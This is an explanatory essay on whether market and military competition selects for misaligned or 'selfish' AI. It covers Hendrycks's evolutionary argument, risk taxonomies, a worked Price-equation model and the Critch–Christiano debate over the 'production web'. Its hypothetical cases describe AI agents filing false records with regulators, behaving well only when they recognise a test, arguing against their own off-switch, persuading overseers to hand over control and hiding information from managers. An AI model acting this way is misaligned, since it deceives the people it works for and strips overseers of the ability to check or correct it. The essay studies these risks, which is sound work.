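# Does competition produce misaligned AI, or are the two separate risks?

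## What misalignment, structural risk and selection mean

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause. Misalignment covers AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Structural risk covers harm from competition and other interactions among firms, states or AI systems, including harm from systems that work as their owners wish. Most lists keep the two separate. Some researchers question this separation because competition helps determine which AI systems firms build, copy and keep, and it may favour systems that act against human wishes.

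A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to run part of its business. Rivals with similar agents are taking its customers. To keep up, the managers change their agent's rule from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". Some months later, a regulator asks for safety records, and the agent sends false ones because the true ones would lead to a fine.

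In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects some less responsible corporations to make this change of rule. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) add in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a business willing to deceive regulators can beat more principled competitors when the deception is lucrative and hard to detect. The false records look like misalignment because an AI system lied to people about what it was doing. They also look like a structural harm, since the managers might have kept the stricter rule if their rivals had kept it too.

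### Misalignment and intent alignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developer or user did not intend. Misalignment ranges from slight, as when a chatbot flatters its users, to severe, as when an agent disables its own monitoring.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes two ways in which misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, people give the system a goal that imperfectly matches the one they have in mind. In one experiment the report cites, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it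 and went to the old spot.

Intent alignment is a narrower idea. A system is intent-aligned when it tries to do what its developer or user wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. If the managers in the opening case knew that their new rule allowed lying to regulators, and would approve of the false records, the agent is intent-aligned with them. If they only meant that it should stop worrying about parking fines, it is misaligned, even though the rule and the records are the same. If the company bought the agent from a developer that forbids fraud, the agent can obey its user and disobey its developer in the same act.

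An AI that is aligned with its owner is therefore not necessarily good for society. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that future AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, and that aligned ones would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think that alignment methods could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, but that many current methods plausibly raise it. Their argument is about misuse and doesn't depend on competition, but it also applies to the opening case, where a more obedient agent would not have protected the regulator.

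Bengio and colleagues use "misaligned" more loosely, for behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. On the widest of these readings, the agent is misaligned whatever its managers wanted. But if whatever harms society counts as misaligned, then competition produces misalignment by definition whenever it produces harm. Under the narrower sense, which refers to the intentions of developers and users, it remains an open question whether competition produces misalignment.

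### Where the category of structural risk came from

In the late 2010s, most discussions divided the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The chain of causes is often much longer, and a government could step in at many earlier points.

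Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, the interlocking schedules of Europe's railways forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise fully or not at all, which contributed to a war that many think began largely for defensive reasons. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the war, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

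Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed testing whether a risk is structural by asking how much it would fall if one agent changed. Harm from misuse or accidents becomes much less likely if, say, a malicious user loses access or an engineer takes more care. From the structural perspective, changing one agent would in many situations leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Structural risk is therefore risk that comes from the incentives and interactions of many actors and that no single actor could remove by changing its own conduct or system.

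They argued that AI and structure can each change the other. Better tracking of missiles and submarines, for example, could make a nuclear deterrent insecure and push even a defensively minded state to escalate first in a crisis. Their example of structure changing AI comes close to misalignment. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the unit.

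The Uber crash was an accident by the usual definition, and competition helped cause it. We can't tell from the crash how much competition contributed, because career worries inside the company pushed in the same direction as the market. The car also had no goals of its own. The crash does show why Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a structural perspective to use alongside accidents and misuse, rather than a third category for risks that are neither.

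Later writers turned the perspective into a category without clear boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structural risks as overlapping with accidents and misuse. It says one could reserve the term for risks where structural causes are especially important, but warns that this narrower category would also be vague.

### How three lists draw the lines

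Google DeepMind's researchers group risks by the kind of remedy they call for. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name four areas:

- misuse, in which a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent;
- mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
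- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or systems, and which changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

"Knowingly" here covers any cause of the harmful output that lies within the system or its training, even one the system could not put into words.

Which category the opening case falls into depends on who developed the agent. If the company bought it from a developer that forbids fraud, the managers' instruction is misuse, provided they meant the agent to deceive. The false filing also fits the definition of misalignment, because the agent knowingly did harm that the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures and say that their risk areas overlap. If the company trained the agent itself and its managers are content with the result, the agent has not gone against its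 developer's intent. The case is then neither misuse nor misalignment, which leaves only structural risk.

But the case doesn't fit that heading well. One manager could have prevented this deception by restoring the old rule, but could not have stopped such deception from spreading through the industry, because the company would have kept losing customers to rivals whose agents lie. The counterfactual test therefore gives different answers for the single act and the industry-wide pattern.

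Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and for which no single agent is at fault. This standard is stricter than the counterfactual test, under which a risk can be structural even if everyone involved behaved badly. Harm caused by a company telling its agent not to get caught does not meet the stricter standard. Rohin Shah, the paper's lead author, also emphasised fault in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that "accident" sounds to him like blame, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

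One of the paper's own examples of misalignment resembles the opening case. A developer trains an AI system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it when it is caught at insider trading. In effect, the system learns the rule "don't get caught" from its rewards rather than from an instruction. Shah and colleagues trace the fault to incorrect training inputs and to what the model learned from them. They hold that misalignment is a property of the AI system, so for given inputs one can assess it by examining the model alone, whereas the other three areas require examining the wider setting. That may well be right about diagnosis, but it leaves open why the developer chose those rewards. The developer might have been careless, or might have been responding to a competitor whose trading system was making more money.

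Hendrycks and colleagues sort the sources of catastrophic AI risk into four types by cause: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational failings (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal to the system). They discuss the change of rule in the opening case under the AI race, in a passage on evolutionary pressures. A separate chapter on rogue AIs covers systems that push a flawed objective to extremes, drift from their original goals, seek power or deceive people. They call these problems more technical than the other risks.

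Deception therefore appears in both chapters, both as a trait that competition rewards and as a problem of controlling a very intelligent system. The overlap is reasonable because "environmental" and "internal" can describe different stages of the same process. Pressure from rivals leads the managers to loosen the rule, and the looser rule gives the agent a reason to lie.

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into three categories: malicious use, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They put misalignment under malfunctions, within a discussion of loss of human control. The opening case is closer to malicious use if the managers wanted the regulator deceived, and is a malfunction if the deception surprised them. It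 becomes systemic only if such agents are in use everywhere. "Systemic" therefore differs from "structural", which depends on whether one actor could have removed the risk. The chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. Competition has no heading of its own, but the report describes it as a pressure on safeguards, because companies that deploy AI may spend less on limiting an agent's access and permissions when such limits are costly or slow to develop.

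Bengio and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, warn that their categories overlap. Categories chosen to divide up the work of prevention are poor evidence that the risks have independent causes. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their paper largely because an AI developer can do little about them alone. That is a sensible reason for a developer, but it isn't evidence about what causes misalignment.

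### Selection

The argument that competition causes misalignment depends on selection. Hendrycks and colleagues take the conditions for selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Things without genes, such as recommendation algorithms, can meet these conditions. A video platform tries several algorithms, keeps the ones that hold viewers longest, builds the next versions from those and discontinues the others. After enough rounds, the surviving algorithms are addictive, even if no engineer intended this.

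AI systems plausibly meet the same conditions. Developers make many different systems, base new models on the successful ones and imitate their rivals' systems. A system's fitness is how much people copy, deploy, imitate or build on it, compared with its competitors.

In the opening case, suppose a lie to the regulator saves a company $10 million, the regulator detects one lie in ten, and the fine is $50 million. A lie then costs $5 million on average, less than it saves, so companies with the looser rule earn more and grow, and others copy them. Even if no manager changes a rule, the companies with strict rules shrink and the typical agent in the market becomes more willing to lie. If the fine is $200 million, the average cost rises to $20 million and the honest agents do better. In Hendrycks's example, similarly, agents risk getting caught only where the fines do not exceed the profits.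 Selection can therefore favour either lying or honesty, depending on what customers, courts and regulators reward.

Selection also acts on behaviour, not directly on motives. An agent that lies because its owner told it to and one that lies for a goal of its own may bring in the same profit and spread equally fast. Only the second is misaligned with its owner, but Hendrycks would call both selfish, because he applies the word to behaviour that increases an AI's own spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends this.

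Researchers disagree about how competition and misalignment are related. Some argue that market and military competition selects for autonomous, self-interested AI, so misalignment is partly a structural problem. Others reply that scenarios in which competition leads to harm are, in some sense, misalignment scenarios, because people whose AI systems really served them would see the danger coming and avoid it. Still others argue that misalignment would arise even without competition, because developers do not yet know how to give a capable system the goals they intend.

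## The case that competition breeds selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape which systems survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents of the future are likely to be selfish. In his lecture slides, he explicitly links competition to misalignment, writing that it "creates misaligned AI agents".

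The conclusion applies only to the agents with the most influence. Some developers may succeed in building altruistic AI, but Hendrycks expects others to build less altruistic agents that outcompete it. To show what would avoid this outcome, he imagines a company called OpenMind that discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI. Its researchers are trustworthy, and they sell the algorithm at a price that discourages anyone else from developing a rival. Because the company has no serious competitors, its researchers' good intentions shape nearly every advanced agent in the world. Hendrycks thinks this scenario is very unlikely.

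He also thinks we can predict some traits of future AI without knowing how engineers will build it, much as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. He bases the prediction on the environment, meaning what firms, armies and customers reward and what they discard, so it is only as reliable as his account of what they reward.

### Variation, retention and differential fitness

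Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness.

He expects variation because he expects many AI agents, not a single one that suddenly goes from incompetent to dominant. Several agents can work in parallel, and buyers want different things. An army needs agents for defence, while a corporation needs agents that make money. Varied groups of AI systems also tend to make more accurate judgements than a single system. Users add further variation by giving their agents different goals and different side-constraints, which are rules such as "don't lie" that limit how an agent may pursue its goal. But for competition to favour selfish agents, the agents must differ in how selfish they are, and thousands of agents that run on the same underlying model may share its dispositions even if they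 follow different instructions.

Retention requires only that each version resemble the one before it, even if change is rapid. Hendrycks lists copying, modification and imitation as ways for this to happen. A developer can copy a model outright, adjust an existing one, or train a new one to behave like a successful rival. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits the architecture, data and training methods of earlier models. Traits can also pass between rival products, as they did when Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

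Differential fitness is the easiest condition to meet, because people adopt some AI systems more than others. Accuracy, low cost and usefulness help a system spread, and so does appearing useful if buyers can't tell the difference.

In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more exact version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A trait must vary among individuals, the variation must persist, and the trait must correlate with how much information individuals leave behind, partly because it causes them to leave more. If the richest firms happened to use agents with weak side-constraints, and those agents spread because the firms advertised heavily, weak constraints would become more common without being selected for. Supporting Hendrycks's argument therefore requires evidence that agents spread because of their weak constraints.

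*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, accepts that AI development meets all three conditions and disputes only that selfishness follows from them.

### The Price equation

The paper makes its case almost entirely in words. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, asked for an actual model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Hendrycks does point to the mathematics he has in mind, which is the Price equation. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

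w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is the value of the trait in each individual, and Δz̄ is the change in its average across the population.
- w is an individual's fitness, here the number of copies or successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the selection term. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer.
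- E(w Δz) is the transmission term. Δz is the difference between an individual and its successors, and the term averages this difference over the population, giving more weight to individuals with more successors.

*Price's equation made clear* explains that "transmission" covers every change that does not come from selection. The equation does not refer to genes, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that it also applies to learning and culture.

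An example with invented numbers shows how it works for AI. Let z be 1 for an agent with weak side-constraints and 0 for an agent with strict ones, so that the average of z is the share of weakly constrained agents. That share starts at 10%. People make 1.1 copies of each weakly constrained agent for every copy they make of each strict one, and every copy is identical to its original.

Average fitness is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.01. The covariance is the average of w times z (0.11) minus the product of their averages (0.101), which is 0.009. The transmission term is zero because the copies are perfect. Dividing 0.009 by 1.01 gives a rise of about 0.9 percentage points, so after one generation the weakly constrained agents make up 10.9% of the population.

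The ratio of weakly constrained agents to strict ones starts at one to nine and grows by a tenth in each generation. It must grow ninefold for the two groups to be equal, which takes just over 23 generations (1.1^23 ≈ 8.95), so weakly constrained agents are a majority by the 24th. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Generation | People copy weakly constrained agents 10% more | Equally | 10% less |
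|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| 24 | 52% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 48 | 92% | 10% | 0.07% |

With perfect copying, weakly constrained agents take over if they have any fitness advantage and disappear if they have any disadvantage. The size of the difference only affects the speed. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, they would still become the majority, but it would take 221 generations.

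The Price equation cannot supply the sign of the covariance. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that we must already know the quantities on both sides of the equation, and that it makes no prediction about the next generation, when the covariance may be different. In the earlier example of the company that lies to its regulator, a larger fine was enough to reverse the sign. The equation supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can act on AI, but the claim that selection favours selfish AI needs separate support.

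The transmission term helps explain what "dominant" selection means. Selection dominates when the advantage weakly constrained agents have in being copied outweighs developers' corrections. Suppose that in every generation developers find 5% of the new copies of these agents and restore the strict rule in them. The share of weakly constrained agents then climbs to 45% and stops there. If developers correct 10% of the copies, the share shrinks from the start, even though people still copy these agents more.

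### Traits that might help an AI spread

Hendrycks expects a positive sign because a weakly constrained agent has more options. An agent that can break the law may rarely do so, but when a crime would benefit it and go unnoticed, it will do better than an agent that never breaks the law. But an agent that often misjudges its chances of getting caught could lose more from the extra options than it gains.

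Deception could spread because people select for what they can observe. Developers reward a model for answers that human evaluators believe to be true. When the model knows more than the evaluators, this can reward it for telling them what they expect to hear. Tests can also favour deception. When the US government required cars to pass emissions tests, Volkswagen installed software that lowered emissions during the test and let them rise on the road. Similarly, if developers discard every AI agent that misbehaves in testing, they still keep any that behave well only when they can tell it's a test.

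To explain how competition could favor self-preservation, Hendrycks compares an AI system that is simple to switch off with one that runs so many of a company's daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. The company is more likely to keep the second system, whether or not that system wants to survive. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) uses this point to answer people who ask why we couldn't just turn a dangerous AI off. He argues that we will select against the AIs that are easy to turn off. Emotional attachment could have the same effect, since people may protest against deleting a charming companion or an AI that pleads with them.

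An agent that acquires more money, information or influence will usually be better at the task its owner gave it. That gives the owner a reason to keep it and others a reason to copy it, so power-seeking can also help an agent spread. But Hendrycks says that neither power-seeking nor self-preservation is the same as selfishness, and that either can reduce fitness. An agent's information might spread further if the agent gives resources to similar agents, or even sacrifices itself for them. His theory predicts traits that help an AI's information spread, and whether these include power-seeking depends on the circumstances.

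Evolution has also produced a good deal of altruism, but Hendrycks doesn't expect it to protect people. Animals help others that may return the favour, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human help. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs would be much more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs has no reason to include humans who slow it down. Very intelligent AIs might discover moral truths and act on them, but this would keep people safe only if reason can discover such truths, the truths are good for humans, and the AIs choose to follow them. AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, a summary of a chapter from Hendrycks's later textbook, adds that relatedness can make altruism benefit an organism, but that no similar mechanism operates on information, which is what selection acts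 on in AI.

Most of these reasons apply to a future in which AIs no longer need people. While humans are the customers, helping them is a good way for an AI to spread. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people would at first select cooperative AIs, but they expect this to change once AIs run most processes and deal mainly with one another. So the case for selfish AI depends heavily on whether people hand over that much control.

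### How people lose control of selection

Hendrycks illustrates the handover of control to AI with a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases, and it does this better than the staff, so she lets it run the inbox and spend money. After months without an error, she checks its work less often to save time. She then gives it open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign. She sees companies that restrict their AIs falling behind, so she hands over more. Eventually her role is largely nominal. Each step is reasonable given the assistant's record and what her competitors are doing.

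Open-ended goals matter as much as a lack of supervision. An executive who asks an agent to improve the layout of a page can look at the page, but if she asks it to find new ways to make money, she may learn only how much it made. She will then keep and expand her use of whichever agents make the most, including those that use methods she would have forbidden.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to speed up combat until commanders can no longer assess a situation in time, which would give them a reason to delegate decisions to AI. They imagine leaders who think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the 10% risk, even if they fully understand the danger and would prefer that both sides hold back. But if holding back only slightly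 raised the chance of defeat, accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe would be a very bad choice.

Once people have given up this much control, the loss can affect which AIs are selected next. Hendrycks expects power-seeking agents to persuade their overseers to delegate more, and self-preserving agents to argue that an accessible off-switch makes them unreliable. If AIs also run the projects that develop new AIs, humans have less influence over the next generation.

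In the worked example, this means a falling rate of correction. If developers cut back on review to save money, and correct 5% of the weakly constrained copies instead of 10%, those agents spread rather than die out. If developers stop checking, the agents spread until they make up almost all of the population. The agents themselves, including their advantage in copying, stay the same throughout.

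Selection could also speed up if generations became shorter, since its effect depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. The 24 generations in the example would take six years with a new generation every three months, but less than a month with a new one every day. Hendrycks thinks that AIs able to modify their own code could go through hundreds or thousands of changes an hour, although a change counts towards selection only if it makes some versions spread more than others.

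He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a system from the 2010s, started with only the basic rules of a game and learned the rest by playing against itself. It was stronger and could play several games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and acquire abilities that their developers did not plan. At each step, performance improved but developers became less able to understand and predict the system.

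This history shows less transparent systems displacing more transparent ones, but it is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because a developer without rivals might also have chosen the method that worked better. A system that is hard to inspect is not necessarily selfish or misaligned, although its developer will find it harder to tell whether it is.

### A process instead of a training accident

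Hendrycks presents his argument as an alternative to an older account of AI risk, in which unreliable training gives a powerful system the wrong goal. An appendix to the paper compares the two in a table. These are some of the main contrasts:

| | Unreliable training causes misalignment | Evolutionary view |
|---|---|---|
| What an advanced AI resembles | An optimiser | A form of life |
| Which AIs matter | One, inside the leading laboratory | Many, acting in the world |
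| Intent | AIs will intend to disempower humanity | AIs can behave selfishly with or without intent |
| How much misalignment is dangerous | Any amount leads to doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| How harm comes about | A fanatical optimiser destroys us | Evolutionary forces erode us |
| Is it enough to align an AI with one person? | Yes | No, because group effects and malicious agents also matter |
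| Remedy | A single airtight solution | Various social and technical measures |

Hendrycks objects that the older account relies on fragile mechanisms. For example, it often assumes that a flaw in training makes an AI value the means to a goal as if it were the goal itself, and a critic can always reply that this flaw may never occur. Selection does not depend on any particular flaw. If agents differ and people keep copying the successful ones, a trait that helps agents spread has many chances to appear and becomes more common whenever it does.

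This is a real advantage, but Hendrycks claims too much for it. He says that because AI development will meet the conditions for natural selection, the remaining question is how intense the selection will be. The worked example shows that the direction of selection is also uncertain. If customers could recognise honest agents and preferred them, intense selection would spread honesty quickly.

The two accounts are also more compatible than the table suggests, because faulty training is one source of the variation that selection acts on. A developer may produce a deceptive agent by accident, and competition may then determine whether that agent stays rare or becomes the industry standard. Hendrycks himself relies on training flaws to explain how rewards can teach a model to flatter its users.

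Competition can also remove misaligned agents. Hendrycks doubts that the AI in the older account's well-known thought experiment, which takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible, would do well against rivals without that goal. The same reasoning should apply to any unintended goal that wastes resources or drives customers away. On his account, then, selection favours only the kinds of misalignment that help an agent spread, or at least don't hold it back.

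### How much "selfish" covers

Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. He says the same of an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers for efficiency. He also counts as selfish an AI that helps engineers build better but less interpretable systems, because it reduces human oversight, and an AI so charming that people become dependent on it. An AI that is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans often counts too, because it is helping agents that carry similar information.

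This broad definition makes it easier to show that successful AIs will be selfish. A cheap and reliable system that replaces human workers will probably spread, and it counts as selfish under this definition. But the system is intent-aligned, because it does what its owner bought it to do. If its developer also meant it for this purpose, it isn't misaligned at all, even though it harms the workers it replaces.

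Hendrycks makes a much stronger claim in his introduction, where he writes that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Motivation concerns what an AI is trying to do, but his definition of selfishness covers only behaviour and its effect on an AI's spread. Evidence that AI is replacing workers supports the claim about behaviour, but it is very little help in judging whether the same systems would turn against their owners.

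He does describe one process, which he calls fitness convergence, that would produce misalignment in the strict sense. If AIs could edit their own values, those that cared about anything other than spreading would be at a disadvantage, and over time spreading would become the main goal of those that remained. No developer or user would have intended that goal. But the process requires AIs that can rewrite their own values, people who fail to stop them, and competition so intense that caring about anything else puts an AI at a disadvantage.

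Whether an owner keeps a successful agent depends partly on whom its success harms. If it harms workers, regulators or rival firms, the owner has good reason to keep the agent, and competition can spread such agents even when the agent is aligned with the owner. If it harms the owner, the agent is more likely to be misaligned, but the owner also has a reason to replace it. Hendrycks argues that the owner might still keep it, either because the agent is good at appearing useful and the owner doesn't notice the harm, or because the owner has become too dependent on it. A company could discover that its agent hides information from the managers and still keep it, because nobody else knows how to run the warehouse.

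## The case that competition stories are misalignment stories

Owners can replace an AI agent that works against them, so it is hard to explain how competition could spread agents that ruin their owners. One attempt is a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. In it, automated companies compete until nobody, including their shareholders, can live on Earth. Several readers commented that this is a story about misaligned AI.

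### The production web

The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff without their help and even handle some conflicts. It spreads to nearly every industry because firms that automate less start to fall behind.

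The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, and over time they trade more with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without input from outside firms. One of the companies develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies.

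Goods are now plentiful and very cheap. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Courts can do little, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

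Critch then varies the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls the underlying pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

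In the production web, the pressure to produce keeps the process moving in the same direction, so Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would be enough. He doesn't reject explanations that focus on individual agents, and he recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the pressure to compete.

### A company that serves its shareholders

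Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the systems in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they do not pursue the goals of their own users and owners. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, developed this objection in a long exchange with Critch.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as maximising production in its industry, but says its true objective lies in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers trained to yield productive business practices. Christiano asks why a company aligned with its shareholders would have such a goal. If every machine in the company is trying to benefit the shareholders, that aim has to disappear at some point, and Critch doesn't explain when or how. Christiano reads the description of the opaque network as a direct statement that the companies are misaligned.

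One automated steel company might be aligned with its shareholders, and another might value steel for its own sake. Both would run their mills as efficiently as they can and trade with the rest of the web, but they would spend their profits differently. The aligned company would invest as much as its shareholders want and pay out the rest, while the other would keep building mills regardless of what its shareholders want.

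Christiano therefore asks at which decision a company with an aligned chief executive stops benefiting people. He considers two answers. The chief executive might hand over to a misaligned successor, but then Kosoy is right. Or the chief executive might want to help people but fear that rivals would overtake it. He then asks what the trade-off is, since the company could accumulate resources much as its rivals do and still let shareholders decide how to use them.

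At the end of the story, the companies still secure electricity and build factories while oxygen and farmland run out. Shareholders need to breathe, so AI systems working for them should put as much effort into securing air as into securing power. Christiano concludes that the systems know they could do much better for their owners and don't care.

Another commenter objected that companies already maximise the value of their shares, which can be bad for the people who hold them. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by destroying a rival whose shares they also own. An AI that maximised the share price might be doing what the managers asked. Christiano's argument therefore requires AI that is aligned with the owners as people, and firms might never ask for that. But this objection does not explain the story's ending, because the managers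 also need air to survive.

### Warnings and bargains

Christiano also asks why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where the industry was heading. It would have reason to even if every other company's AI were misaligned, because it would need human help to avoid the outcome. He allows that the danger might be invisible to the AI systems too, but it's hard to say why without knowing how the process works. Critch replies that, to keep up with rivals, boards would already have told their chief executives to stop checking in with them.

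A warning is little use to a board that cannot stop its competitors, but aligned AI systems could also negotiate. One commenter expected several automated chief executives to reach the same conclusion independently, propose a joint scheme to their boards and then arrange it with one another. Suppose ten companies are draining the same underground reservoir, and each would accept a limit if the other nine did. Their AI systems could draft the agreement, measure everyone's use and report violations. Critch describes companies that are excellent at making deals, so he needs to explain why they would fail to make this one.

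One possible reason is that a sale needs only two willing parties, whereas a limit on water use may need nearly everyone to join, and each member gains by cheating. Christiano agrees that an aligned system does not automatically succeed at bargaining.

Kosoy answers that if the first aligned AI systems are bad at cooperating, their owners can delegate the problem by asking them to design better cooperators. She adds that an uncooperative AI has an incentive to make itself cooperative if it sees even a small chance that its peers will do the same. She thinks it plausible, though in need of more research, that aligning each AI with its owner would be enough to solve cooperation too. Her point about self-modification is less secure than her point about delegation, because an AI that becomes cooperative while its rivals do not may lose to them unless it can tell which ones will reciprocate and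 cooperate only with those.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, extended the argument to governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and had an even larger share of the AI industry. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman expects that if honest AI advisers told these countries' leaders that everyone, including them, was about to die, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. He thinks that aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk.

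He acknowledges that the balance could change if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. He also acknowledges that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, although he thinks they probably wouldn't.

### What competition decides, and what it leaves open

Christiano accepts that competition pushes firms to produce and invest a great deal, but he argues that it doesn't determine what people eventually do with the proceeds. The market rewards a steel company for making steel, whether the company values steel for its own sake or only as a way to pay for its owners' retirement.

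Owners who spend money on retirement have less to reinvest and so fall behind, but Christiano thinks this happens very slowly. If the average saver saves 99% of income and one owner saves 95%, he estimates that the owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. In a simple model where everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is smaller, about 31%. The table applies that model to other saving rates.

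| Fraction of income the owner saves | Growth in the owner's wealth | Owner's share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070 times | 11% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

Christiano puts the global savings rate at about 25%, so his argument works only if people save much more than they do now. He thinks they could, because keeping people safe at their current quality of life would take only a small part of a rapidly growing income. Someone whose income has grown a hundredfold can keep their old standard of living on 1% of it, if prices stay the same. He also notes that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this process takes away. The owner in the bottom row is ten times richer than before, but would still be in danger if the high savers could outbid everyone else for farmland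 or seize it.

For the very long run, Christiano relies on an argument from Shulman's 2012 blog post. Shulman imagines two groups settling the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with worthwhile lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were certain to capture almost everything, there would be little point in trying to secure a good future. But Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they too can expand at close to the maximum speed. They have a reason to hurry, since more territory means room for more good lives, and they can leave most of the enjoyment until later.

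But people living through the rise of a production web can't put off eating and breathing. Christiano answers that their needs would take up only a small fraction of the wealth they start with. That depends on how much it costs to keep the environment habitable. He considers whether this could become very expensive relative to the size of the economy, but finds no version of that scenario plausible.

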